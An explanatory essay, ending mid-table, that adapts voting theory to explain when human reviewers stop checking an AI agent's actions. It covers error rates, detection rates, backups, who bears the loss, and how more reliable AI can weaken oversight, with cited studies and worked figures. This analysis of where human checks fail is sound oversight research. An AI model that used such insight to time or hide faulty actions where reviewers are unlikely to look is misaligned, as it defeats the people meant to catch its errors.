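# Why human reviewers skip checking AI actions: what voting theory explains and what it does not

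## What is the calculus of voting, and why compare reviewing an AI's actions with it?

The calculus of voting is a model from political economy that explains why people vote or stay at home. A person weighs the time and effort of voting against the benefit of a better outcome, discounted by the chance that a single vote will bring it about. People who supervise AI systems face a similar decision, often many times a day, when they are prompted to approve an action before the system takes it.

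An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. Before running a command that would delete a folder, the agent stops and shows a prompt with buttons to approve or refuse. The programmer clicks "approve" without reading the command. Two colleagues have the same session open and could also have read it, but neither does. The deletion is harmless if the folder holds temporary files, but if it holds the only copy of a week's measurements, any one of the three could have saved them by taking half a minute to read the command.

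A person can review an AI agent's work before an action, through an approval prompt, or after the agent has finished, by reading the changed code or drafted letter before anyone relies on it. In both cases, the reviewer is the person who has to approve or stop the work. Checking means examining an action closely enough to have a real chance of finding an error. Skipping means letting the action through, or approving it, without checking. A one-second glance followed by a click is a skip, even though the software records an approval. A reviewer who suspects an error can flag it, which means reporting it so that the action stops or somebody looks again. A reviewer can also flag an action without checking it, or check an action and find no reason to flag it.

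Skipping a review has a different effect from abstaining in an election. A voter who abstains adds nothing to either side and leaves the decision to those who vote, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading has in effect voted yes. Reviewers abstain in the voter's sense only when they leave the decision to someone else, for example by passing a prompt to a colleague.

### The rule and its terms

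In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Downs (1957) applied the economist's idea of rational choice to politics. "Rational" here describes a person's means, not their ends. A rational person pursues a goal, whatever it is, using as few scarce resources as possible. Downs's example is a monk who empties his mind of all logical thought in order to contemplate God, which is rational by this definition. A rational voter likewise compares the resources voting takes with what it achieves. Voting takes resources in every election, but it achieves something only when one vote decides the result.

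Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, gave the comparison its lasting form. A person votes if

pB + D > C

and abstains if the left side is smaller. Usher (2011), in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, sets out the terms with a worked example. B is the benefit to this one person if the preferred party wins. Usher puts it at $10,000, meaning that the person would need $10,000 in compensation to be equally well off under the other party. C is the cost of voting, which in the example is $20 worth of time and trouble. Some later writers count more under this heading. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, include the cost of obtaining and digesting information, which for somebody reviewing a computer command would be nearly the whole of it.

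The chance that the vote is pivotal is p. A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given what everyone else does. D is the value that the person places on voting as a duty. No probability multiplies D, since the voter has done the duty whether the party wins by one vote or loses by a million. (Usher also records a suggestion by the economist Gordon Tullock that some people simply enjoy taking part, as they enjoy supporting a football team. Theorists often fold that into D as well.)

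If we ignore duty for now, Usher's voter should go to the polls only if p exceeds C/B, which is 20/10,000, or 1 in 500.

### How likely is one vote to decide the outcome?

Suppose two parties compete and a coin toss settles a tie. One extra vote can then matter in two cases. If the other votes are evenly split, it turns a coin toss into a win. If the voter's preferred party is one vote behind, it turns a loss into a coin toss. In either case the vote raises the party's chance of winning by one half, so p is half the probability that one of these cases occurs.

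To find that chance, Usher imagines each of the other voters drawing a preference from an urn of red and blue balls. With 100 other voters and equal numbers of each colour, there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Exactly fifty people vote for each party in about 1.01 × 10²⁹ of them, so the chance of a tie is about 8% and p is about 4%. For N other voters, the chance of a tie is close to √(2/πN).

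Because p falls with the square root of the electorate's size, an electorate a hundred times larger makes a tie only ten times less likely. An uneven split between the two sides can lower p much more. In *To vote or not to vote*, Owen and Grofman (1984) derive an approximation for the case where each voter favours one side with a probability s other than one half. The chance of a tie is then multiplied by a further factor of about e raised to the power −2N(s − ½)², where N is the size of the electorate. Even a small lead therefore makes a tie very unlikely when the electorate is large.

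The chance that one vote decides an election depends on both the number of voters and the closeness of the race. With 5 million expected voters and an exactly even race, that chance would be about 1 in 5,600. A split of 50.1 to 49.9 makes it about 22,000 times smaller, or roughly 8 in a billion. Timothy Feddersen gives this figure in a review of the turnout literature, using a formula by the game theorist Roger Myerson that treats the number of voters as random too.

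For each case in the table, the last column divides a $20 cost by p to give the personal stake at which a voter with no sense of duty would break even.

| Other voters | Expected split | Chance that one vote decides | Stake that repays a $20 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50–50 | 4% | $500 |
| 1,000 | 60–40 | about 2 in 100 billion | over $1 trillion |
| 1 million | 50–50 | 1 in 2,500 | $50,000 |
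| 1 million | anywhere between 48–52 and 52–48 | 1 in 80,000 | $1.6 million |
| 5 million | 50.1–49.9 | 8 in a billion | $2.5 billion |

The fourth row comes from a cruder method, which Usher calls the common sense model. The voter looks at past elections, concludes that the party will get between 48% and 52% of a million votes, and treats all 40,000 outcomes as equally likely, so the chance of a tie is 1 in 40,000. Usher admits that the limits are arbitrary. But the urn has a worse fault, because it assumes that the voter knows the lean of the electorate exactly. If the lean shifts from 50% to 51% in an electorate of a million, a tie is twenty standard deviations from the expected result, and its chance falls to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. No real voter knows the lean that well. So p mostly reflects what somebody believes about the other voters, and reasonable people looking at the same race can differ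 over it by orders of magnitude.

### The paradox of turnout

None of the larger elections in the table comes close to the 1 in 500 chance that Usher's voter needs. Riker and Ordeshook started from the existing theory's implication that people usually can't expect to gain enough from voting to justify the time and effort. Yet turnout in American presidential elections has been around 52% to 62% over some ninety years, according to figures that Meir and Ghalme cite. Morris Fiorina, a political scientist, called this the paradox that ate rational choice theory. It is usually known as the paradox of turnout or the paradox of not voting.

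One way out starts from the fact that p depends on how many others vote. If every citizen decides that voting is pointless, nobody votes, and then a single vote would decide the election. Owen and Grofman therefore look for an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Each citizen votes with some small probability, and just enough people turn out to make voting worth its cost. If the cost is one thousandth of the benefit, the equilibrium number of voters is about 640,000 when support is evenly split, on the order of 10,000 when it is split 51 to 49, and about 200 when it is split 60 to 40. These numbers do not grow with the number of eligible voters, so turnout in a country with a hundred million of them would be less than 1%. Owen and Grofman conclude that most people who vote must do so for some reason other than the wish to affect the result.

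Palfrey (2005), in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*, points out that the theory can also have an equilibrium in which nearly everyone votes, even among millions, when two parties are evenly matched, because full turnout on both sides keeps the race close to a tie. That result requires a good deal of coordination and does not hold under more realistic assumptions. In Meir and Ghalme's model, voting costs differ from person to person and voters correctly compute their chances of deciding the election. As the electorate grows, the only remaining equilibrium has just the people with costs at or near zero voting, so the party with more such people wins, regardless of which party the majority prefers.

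The second way to resolve the paradox is the duty term. If D is larger than C, a person votes even when p is zero. Many critics find this too easy, because it explains turnout by supposing that people get something out of voting. Any behaviour becomes rational once the theorist may add a private satisfaction of the right size. A decade earlier, Downs had warned against concluding that whatever people do must have been worth it to them, since otherwise they would not have done it. He therefore counted behaviour at elections as rational only if it served to select a government. A man who votes for the party he likes less, to avoid his wife's tantrums, may be acting sensibly at home, but in Downs's model he is politically irrational. A vote cast purely from duty would seem to be politically irrational too.

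Ordeshook (2006) answered the charge of circularity in a short retrospective on the 1968 article. Economists assume that diners enter restaurants because they are hungry, not to reduce hunger in the world, and nobody calls that circular. Ordeshook argued that a private motive for voting should be no more suspect. The reply is fair up to a point, since duty is a real motive and a theory of turnout should allow for it. But there is evidence of hunger besides eating, such as the hours since the last meal, and D needs separate evidence too. A theorist who infers D only from the fact that someone voted is still reasoning in a circle.

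Ordeshook also recalls that the article's first aim was to show that people respond to how competitive an election is, rather than to save the rationality of voting. Read that way, the calculus is a theory of changes in turnout. A large D may account for most of the people who vote, while p, B and C determine whether people near the margin do. This yields predictions that an experiment can refute: turnout should rise when a race tightens or voting gets easier, and fall as the electorate grows.

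### What happened when researchers tested it

Real elections are poor tests because researchers cannot observe a person's cost of voting, how much that person values winning, or what they believe about p. In a laboratory, researchers can set the cost and the value of winning. They can also remove most of D by never mentioning elections. Participants instead decide whether to buy a "token" for their team, and the team with more tokens wins a prize.

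Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They formed electorates of 3, 9, 27 and 51 people, each split into two teams. The larger team had one more member than the other in toss-up elections and twice as many in landslides, so the two conditions were identical with three people. Each participant drew a private cost of voting at random and knew only the range from which the others' costs were drawn. In equilibrium, people vote if their own cost is below a cut-off and abstain if it is above. The theory predicts that turnout falls as the electorate grows and is higher in toss-ups than in landslides. It also predicts that, except in the smallest electorate, turnout is higher on the smaller team, whose members are less tempted to leave the voting to others.

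Levine and Palfrey observed all three, though turnout was slightly lower than predicted in the small electorates and slightly higher in the large ones. They account for this with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people pick the better option more often than the worse one but not always, and err more often when the two options pay nearly the same. Such errors lower turnout where nearly everyone ought to vote and raise it where nearly everyone ought to abstain. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-person version and asked participants to state their cut-offs directly. They again found the effects of closeness and of being on the smaller team, but turnout was significantly higher than in the original experiment, and random error explained only part of the difference.

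The evidence for the size effect is less consistent than for the other two. In an earlier experiment by Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans, with electorates of 12, 14 and 28, turnout under winner-take-all rules fell from around 50% to about 20% over the rounds, and the size of the electorate made almost no difference. Palfrey attributes this to the design, which allowed several equilibria and so left participants guessing which one the others would play. His explanation is plausible, though he co-authored the rival experiment.

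These studies infer people's beliefs about p from their actions, but Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, asked people directly. They ran seven sessions, each with 20 students split into two fixed teams of ten. In each of 20 rounds, a student could buy a token for 18 cents, and every member of the winning team received a dollar. With B at one dollar and C at 18 cents, the rule is to buy a token if the chance of being decisive is above 0.18 and otherwise keep the money. In four of the sessions, students first stated that chance as a number and earned up to ten cents more for accuracy.

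On average, the students estimated their chance of being decisive at 0.33, more than twice the true frequency of 0.149 in those sessions. A session with a shorter explanation of "decisive" gave nearly the same average, so confusing instructions were probably not the cause. The estimates became somewhat more accurate with experience. In one session, almost no choice was decisive after the early rounds, and by the end the students' estimates had fallen to match the observed frequency.

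The students' beliefs affected their behaviour, but only weakly. Of those who put their chance of deciding the round above 0.18, and so by the theory should all have bought a token, 52% did. Of those who put it below 0.18, 60% abstained. Duffy and Tavits estimate that an otherwise typical student had a 15% chance of buying when certain of making no difference and a 34% chance when certain of deciding the round. The theory predicts this increase, but it also predicts that a person who is sure that 18 cents will bring in a dollar will pay every time, and most did not.

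Total turnout was still 47% in the sessions that asked about beliefs and 39% in those that did not, compared with a prediction of about 50%. A researcher who saw only these totals might have judged the theory fairly successful, because individual errors largely cancelled out. The students also earned about 1% more than they would have by playing the equilibrium exactly, so they had little reason to improve.

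Another laboratory study, *What makes voters turn out*, separates voters who expect a landslide loss from voters who expect a landslide win, two groups that most experiments lump together. Both are equally unlikely to cast the deciding vote, so turnout should be low in both groups and high among voters who expect a close election. Turnout was indeed higher in elections that participants expected to be close than in all the others combined. But when the researchers split up the others, they found that turnout moved in a single direction from expected landslide loss to expected landslide win. The chance of casting the deciding vote was therefore not the only thing that influenced these participants.

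The theory does worse outside the laboratory. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) studied voters during the 2010 elections for US state governors. They asked people how close they thought the race would be, showed some a poll with a tight contest and others a poll with a comfortable lead, and then asked again. Like the Pittsburgh students, people greatly overestimated the chance of a very close result. They revised their beliefs in the expected direction after seeing the polls, but their turnout did not change. A much larger randomised trial in 2014 also found little relationship between how close a race looked in the polls people were shown and whether they voted.

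How much this counts against the calculus is debatable. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how far the polls really shifted beliefs. The arithmetic above also supports the theory, because in a race with millions of voters p is minute whether or not the contest is close, so a voter who computed it correctly would hardly react to a poll. But D must then explain nearly all turnout in large elections. This defence also fits poorly with the finding that people overrate the chance of a near tie, since news of a comfortable lead ought to matter to someone who believes p is sizeable.

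The calculus of voting predicts the direction of change fairly well in small groups where a choice has a visible cost, but it poorly predicts which individuals will accept that cost. In mass elections, it doesn't explain the level of turnout or, according to the best field evidence, how turnout responds to a tightening race.

### Reviewers as voters

A reviewer of an AI agent's actions, like a voter, always spends time and attention on an act that rarely changes the outcome. Reading the agent's command takes the programmer half a minute. The check changes nothing if the command is harmless, as it nearly always is, if the programmer misses a fault, or if a colleague would have caught the fault anyway. The variables in the voting model apply to review with little change. C is the time and attention a check takes, B is the harm avoided by stopping a faulty action, D is the professional duty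 the reviewer feels to check, and p is the chance that the check makes the difference. In an election p is small because many people vote, but in review it can be small even for someone working alone, because most of the agent's actions don't need to be stopped.

Political economists developed this model for voters and tested it on voters and on students buying tokens. Nobody appears to have fitted it to people who review AI agents' actions. Voters in a laboratory overrate their own influence, but it is a guess that reviewers do too, and they could easily underrate it instead. Duffy and Tavits told their students after every round whether their choice had been decisive, and the students' estimates gradually became more accurate. A programmer who approves a faulty command without reading it, however, may not hear about the fault for weeks.

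The size of the group is a better reason to take the comparison seriously. Three people with access to one agent's session are the same size group as the smallest elections that Levine and Palfrey ran. The theory predicted turnout in those elections more accurately than it ever has in a presidential race, though it overestimated how many people would vote. No experiment has yet measured whether a review team of three would also check less often than the theory predicts.

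## When is checking an AI's action worth the reviewer's effort?

The calculus of voting is easiest to adapt for a reviewer who works alone. Four probabilities, multiplied together, give the chance that this person's check is pivotal. Each assumes that the conditions before it hold:

- q, the error rate, is the share of the AI's actions that contain an error worth stopping.
- d, the detection rate, is the chance that a reviewer who checks a faulty action finds the error.
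- s is the chance that no other safeguard would have caught that error.
- h is the chance that people heed the flag.

The reviewer checks if

q × d × s × h × L + D > c

where L is the loss that the reviewer would personally bear if the error went through, and D and c are duty and cost, as in the voting model.

Suppose that 1% of a coding agent's commands are faulty and that a programmer who reads a faulty command spots the problem 60% of the time. No test or backup would catch an error the programmer misses, and a refusal always stops the command, so s and h are both 1. An error would cost the programmer $200 in unpaid repair work and embarrassment, and reading a command takes $1 worth of time. Leaving duty aside, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $200 = $1.20, which is more than the time it takes, so the programmer reads the command. If the company then installs a backup that catches half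 of such errors, s falls to 0.5 and the check is worth only $0.60, so the programmer approves the command without reading it.

These figures are invented, but an experiment roughly indicates realistic values for d and c. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. The 39% is probably too low an estimate of d, because it includes people who barely looked, and the extra five minutes are probably too high an estimate of c, because they include repair time. Still, five minutes at $30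 an hour costs $2.50, while even an advanced programmer's check would be worth only $1.14 at the example's error rate and personal loss.

Reviewers also flag some sound actions. If a reviewer flags a share f of sound actions, and each false alarm costs the reviewer F in delay and lost credibility, the value of a check falls by (1 − q) × f × F. A programmer who stops 5% of sound commands at $10 each loses about 50 cents per check, which reduces the $1.20 to $0.70. Sound commands outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate can make checking not worth the effort. The programmer could flag only the most suspicious commands, but would then miss more of the faulty ones.

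How readily a reviewer should flag an action depends on how bad a missed catastrophe is compared with a false alarm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats letting a catastrophic action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, a 2% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify stopping an otherwise safe action. Turan chose the ratio rather than measuring it, and a reviewer who would suffer little from the catastrophe would use a much lower one.

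Some evidence suggests that people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave people mazes to solve with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. These results fit the roles of c and L in the inequality, although solving a maze for a bonus is very different from approving commands all day.

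### Three reasons a check may change nothing

In the original example, a check is pivotal for about one command in 167 (0.6%). Most of the other checks change nothing because the command is fine. Skipping those would do no harm, but the reviewer cannot tell in advance which ones they are.

A check is also redundant if a colleague or an automatic test would have caught the error. Colleagues, however, may each skip the check because they expect another to do it. A test that catches half of all errors will tend to catch the obvious ones, which a human reviewer is also most likely to find. So when a reviewer catches an error, the chance that the test would have missed it may be well below one half. Participants in the Python experiment readily noticed defects when a failed test and a comment pointed to them, but mostly missed defects without such signals.

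Finally, the reviewer may find and flag the error but be ignored. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call a reviewer's choices "pseudo-options" when they only seem to influence the system, as with a stop button that doesn't work. Warnings can also be ignored in organisations that could act on them. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised trades, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its internal risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, open with this case and propose a measure of how much a person contributes to outcomes. It is the share of the total uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the system observed and chose. The measure is zero if those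 observations and choices fully determine the outcome, so a reviewer who approves everything would score zero even with a working stop button.

Only the first kind of irrelevance applies to a sole approver with a working stop button and no backup, because no faulty action can go ahead without this person's approval. If an action is faulty, checking it changes the outcome with probability d (60% in the example), which is far more influence than any voter has in a national election. But the approver has to decide whether to check before knowing if there is a fault and, since faults are rare, can reasonably conclude that checking isn't worth the effort.

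### Who bears the loss?

So far L has been the programmer's own loss. Suppose the same error costs the company $10,000 in lost data and angry customers. With the backup in place, the check that is worth 60 cents to the programmer is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $30 to the company. Over 1,000 commands, skipping saves $1,000 of the programmer's time and adds $30,000 to the company's expected losses. Economists call this an externality, meaning that part of the cost of a choice falls on somebody other than the person who makes it. The programmer may understand the odds perfectly and still make the wrong choice for the company. (The gap can also run the other way. A reviewer who expects to be out of a job after one missed error may check far more than the employer would want.)

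Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build this conflict into a model of a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. A worker who finds an error also has to redo the task. In our example without a backup, if catching a fault leaves the programmer with $50 of extra work, the gain from catching it falls from $200 to $150. The check is then worth $0.90, so the programmer skips it. For the company, $50 of work is small compared with a $10,000 loss. Huang and colleagues prove that access to AI can make workers who are poor at finding its errors less valuable to an institution, even though each worker makes the best choice for themselves.

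They also show how to estimate these quantities from records, using data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays both with and without AI. The clinician alone matched the experts' labels on 44.7% of cases, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. Working with the AI took about a third less time, so using it could benefit a clinician paid by the case while making the diagnoses worse. The example illustrates the method, but one clinician and 38 cases are too few to support a finding about radiology.

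Checking an AI's action also takes time that the reviewer could spend on other work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who divides effort among projects, so putting more care into one means completing fewer overall. In the model, the firm pays for the AI on every project and the worker doesn't, which gives the worker a reason to take on more projects and put less effort into each than the firm would like.

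### The error rate at which checking stops

Setting the two sides of the reviewer's inequality equal and solving for q gives the error rate below which the reviewer stops checking:

q* = (c − D) / (d × s × h × L)

The table applies this to the example, assuming that a check costs $1, the reviewer feels no duty to check, and people always heed flags. The threshold is higher in the row with false alarms because of their cost.

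| Whose decision | Value of a check if q = 1% | Checking stops below |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, no backup | $1.20 | 1 error in 120 |
| Reviewer, no backup, 5% false alarms at $10 each | $0.70 | 1 in 80 |
| Reviewer, no backup, finds only 39% of faults | $0.78 | 1 in 78 |
| Reviewer, backup catches half | $0.60 | 1 in 60 |
| Company, backup catches half | $30 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Company, no backup | $60 | 1 in 6,000 |

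With the backup in place, the reviewer and the company disagree about whether to check any AI whose error rate is between one in 3,000 actions and one in 60. A sense of duty worth 50 cents would halve the reviewer's thresholds in the rows without false alarms. If the sense of duty (D) outweighs the effort of checking (c), the reviewer would check even an AI that never makes mistakes.

A fixed one-dollar check is a simplification, because a reviewer can also glance at a command or skim it. Rational-inattention models let people choose how closely to look, and assume that looking takes more effort the more uncertainty it removes. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, find that people in such a model still stop looking altogether when the chance of a fault is low enough. If a right decision is worth 1, and λ is the effort of removing one unit of uncertainty, measured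 on the same scale, they stop once that chance falls to 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1). With λ at 0.25, that happens at 1.8%.

### What happens when the AI gets better

Suppose an update halves the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.5%. Without a backup, the programmer's check is now worth 60 cents instead of $1.20, so the programmer stops checking. Before the update, 10 in every 1,000 commands were faulty, the programmer caught six on average, and four got through. After the update, five are faulty and all of them get through. The error rate would have to drop below 0.4% for fewer errors to get through than before the update.

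This reversal depends on the check being all or nothing. In the model by Boyacı and colleagues, where attention is adjustable and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a better AI never increases the total number of wrong decisions, but it may not reduce it either. With λ at 0.25, their formulas give a combined error rate of 1.8% whether the AI is wrong 10% or 5% of the time, because the person pays less attention to the better AI, which cancels the improvement. Wrong approvals rise slightly, from 16.5 to 17.4 per 1,000, while wrong refusals fall. Decisions improve only when the AI's own error rate falls below 1.8%, and by then the person has stopped checking.

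Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that AI advice cannot make decisions worse on average when there are only two possible states of the world, such as "sound" and "faulty", but can when there are three. In their example, a patient has a mild condition, a severe one, or one for which the treatment would be harmful. Without the AI, a doctor would order tests before choosing. The AI's advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip the tests, even though they would have led to better choices. A command that deletes a folder can also have three possible states, since it may be intended, careless but recoverable, or disastrous, so the two-state result may not apply to it.

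Reviewers need not check as much as before. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking 1,000 commands costs $1,000 and prevents three errors. If the total loss from each error is $200, the checks prevent $600 of damage and the programmer is right to drop them. If the company loses $10,000 per error, the checks prevent $30,000 of damage and are worth their cost. In Qi and Wang's model, a worker who judges the AI accurately benefits from putting less effort into each project as the AI improves, because the time saved goes into completing more projects. A worker who overrates the AI reduces effort too much, and over some range a better AI then produces worse joint results. If the worker underrates the AI, results still improve, but more slowly.

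A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors if the AI does more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%. The paper also notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If so, d falls along with q, and the value of a check falls faster than the error rate.

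Checking less is most dangerous when errors are rare but extremely expensive. Suppose one command in 100,000 would cost the company $10 million. A check that finds 60% of such errors is worth $60 to the company. But if the most the reviewer can lose is a job worth $100,000, the same check is worth only 60 cents to them. Larger disasters widen this gap because the reviewer's maximum loss stays the same.

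Paying reviewers for correct results is an expensive way to close it. If the AI errs 1% of the time and a check catches 60% of errors, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 0.6 percentage points. A reviewer with nothing else at stake would then need a reward of $167 per correct result to justify a $1 check. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward would have to be $1,667. Nearly all of this money pays the reviewer for work the AI got right on its own. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that with any pay rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof assumes pay cannot be negative, so it does not cover a large fine for each missed error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call the underlying problem the human-AI contracting paradox.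 *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, says a firm facing this paradox might rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

A more reliable AI may also erode the reviewer skill that d depends on. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as keeping their skill by dealing with the AI's failures and losing it while the AI handles cases for them. If skill grows and fades at equal rates, people must work on 91% of cases themselves to keep their skill when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 99% when it fails 1% of the time. That share is lower if people also learn from checking correct work.

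### What a reviewer who skips cannot learn

The reviewer never sees q directly. Suppose the programmer believes the error rate is 0.5% and has sensibly stopped checking, and then another update raises it to 3%. A check is now worth $3.60, but the programmer doesn't know that. A person who doesn't vote can still read the election result in the newspaper, but a programmer who approves a faulty command learns of the fault only if the damage comes to light and somebody traces it back to that command. Until then, the approval history shows no reported errors, whether or not the agent is reliable.

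Checking badly can also make an AI's record look better than it is. When participants in the Python experiment missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A reviewer in that position counts the faulty action as evidence that the AI is reliable. This need not distort the decision to check, because the inequality uses q multiplied by d, which is the share of checks that find an error. A reviewer can observe that share without knowing q or d, but only by continuing to check, and will still underestimate how many errors are getting through.

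The problem can persist even when a reviewer learns rationally from experience. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only if they decide to act, so patients who never have the biopsy provide no evidence. Under some conditions, the supervisor never settles whether the machine is better than they are and keeps overruling it occasionally, while under others they may wrongly conclude that it is better. Decisions about an agent's commands also affect what the reviewer can learn, but the evidence is selected differently, because a refused command never runs and an approved command that seems to succeed may hide a slow failure.

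People seem to respond to errors they see, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but the numbers are small, and detection across all tasks was no higher after an obvious failure than before one. If reviewers updated rationally, a single success would be unlikely to cancel out the effect of a failure.

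A check can therefore also improve later decisions, a benefit the inequality omits. If the error rate has risen to 3%, a programmer who checks 100 commands has an 84% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 26% at the old rate of 0.5%. The 100 checks cost $100, and a programmer who weighs each command separately makes none of them.

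## Why would someone abstain because their vote might decide the outcome?

In the models so far, people stay at home or skip a check because the effort outweighs the likely benefit. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) describes a reason to abstain that applies even when voting takes no effort. A poorly informed voter may prefer not to vote because, if their vote changes the result, it will most likely do so by overriding voters who know more.

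"The Swing Voter's Curse" starts from the puzzle of why people who are already in the polling booth leave some questions blank. In the Illinois elections of 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. At least 960,000 people therefore cast a ballot but skipped the amendment, although marking it would have taken seconds. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since constitutional proposals come first on an Illinois ballot.

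### An election with a 90% favourite

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive or cheap to carry out. Everyone prefers the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many voters are informed. The uninformed voters know only that there is a 90% chance the cost is high.

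Suppose all the uninformed voters support the status quo because it is the better choice nine times out of ten. Any one of them should then switch to the alternative, despite believing that it is probably worse. If the cost is high, the informed voters also choose the status quo, and it wins whatever any one person does. A single uninformed vote can change the result only when the cost is low, because only then do the informed voters choose the alternative. In that case, a vote for the status quo is a mistake.

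That advice fails if everybody follows it. If all uninformed voters choose the alternative, one of their votes can matter only when the informed voters have opposed them, which means the cost is high. Each uninformed voter would then rather support the status quo.

An uninformed voter can solve this problem by abstaining. If the other uninformed voters also abstain, the informed voters decide the election, and they are always right. An uninformed voter who votes anyway can change the result only if exactly one informed person votes, because two or more would all vote the same way and outvote them. Even then, the uninformed voter can change the result only by opposing the informed one and forcing a tie, which a coin toss settles. The table gives the chance that the wrong side wins when exactly one informed person votes.

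| What the uninformed voter does | If the cost is high (90%) | If the cost is low (10%) | Chance that the wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the status quo | Right side wins | Coin toss | 5% |
| Votes for the alternative | Coin toss | Right side wins | 45% |
| Abstains | Right side wins | Right side wins | 0% |

The name "swing voter's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease of uncertain value, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so winning suggests that it bid too much. A sensible bidder asks what the lease is probably worth if its bid is the highest. Similarly, a voter should ask what is probably true if their vote decides the election.

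### Why the result holds more generally

Feddersen and Pesendorfer extend the example to electorates that include partisans, who support one candidate whatever the facts. They prove that an uninformed, nonpartisan voter who expects to do equally well by voting for either candidate does strictly better by abstaining.

Such a voter might as well choose by tossing a coin. If the other votes are evenly split, a random vote does just what the official tie-break would have done. If one candidate is a single vote behind, the random vote has one chance in two of going to that candidate and producing a tie, and so one chance in four of changing the winner. If a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gain from voting instead of abstaining is

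¼ × [P(the right candidate is one vote behind) − P(the wrong candidate is one vote behind)]

This is negative because informed votes all go to the right candidate, so the wrong one is more likely to trail. In a large electorate both probabilities are tiny, which makes the loss small but doesn't turn it into a gain.

In this model, if partisans favour one side, some uninformed voters vote for the other side to cancel the imbalance, and the rest abstain. In a large electorate, the winner is then almost always the candidate fully informed voters would have chosen.

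The argument assumes that informed voters want what the uninformed voter wants. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) adds a smaller group of independents who want the opposite result in every situation. Uninformed members of the larger group still face the curse, but those in the smaller group do better by voting, because an informed vote is more likely to go against them. The election can leave as many as two-thirds of the electorate dissatisfied. Reviewers of an AI agent's actions may also have conflicting aims. For example, a colleague who has to deliver the software tonight may fully understand a risky command and still want it to run.

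Feddersen and Pesendorfer also divide people into those who know the answer and those who know nothing. In McMurray (2013), *Aggregating Information by Voting*, expertise comes in degrees. Some citizens defer to better-informed ones, but those with moderate expertise keep voting even as the number of experts grows large. Turnout in simple examples stays around 50% to 60%.

### Do less informed people abstain?

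*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) tested the theory on small groups. Some members learned the right answer and others did not, and participants knew only how likely any member was to be informed. In some versions, partisans always backed one side. As the theory predicts, uninformed participants often abstained, and when there were partisans, uninformed participants tended to vote against the partisans' side. They did not fully compensate for the curse, and individuals differed, but turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions were close to the predictions.

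In a committee, people often know who the experts are, and even the experts can be wrong. *Let the Experts Decide?* (Morton and Tyran, 2008) studied this case with 141 participants in Copenhagen. Groups of three had to find which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private hint and knew how reliable everyone's hints were. They could vote for either box or abstain. Each member gained 30 points if the majority was correct and lost 70 if it was wrong.

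| Reliability of the hints | Group is right if all vote | Group is right if only the better informed vote | Less informed members who abstained |
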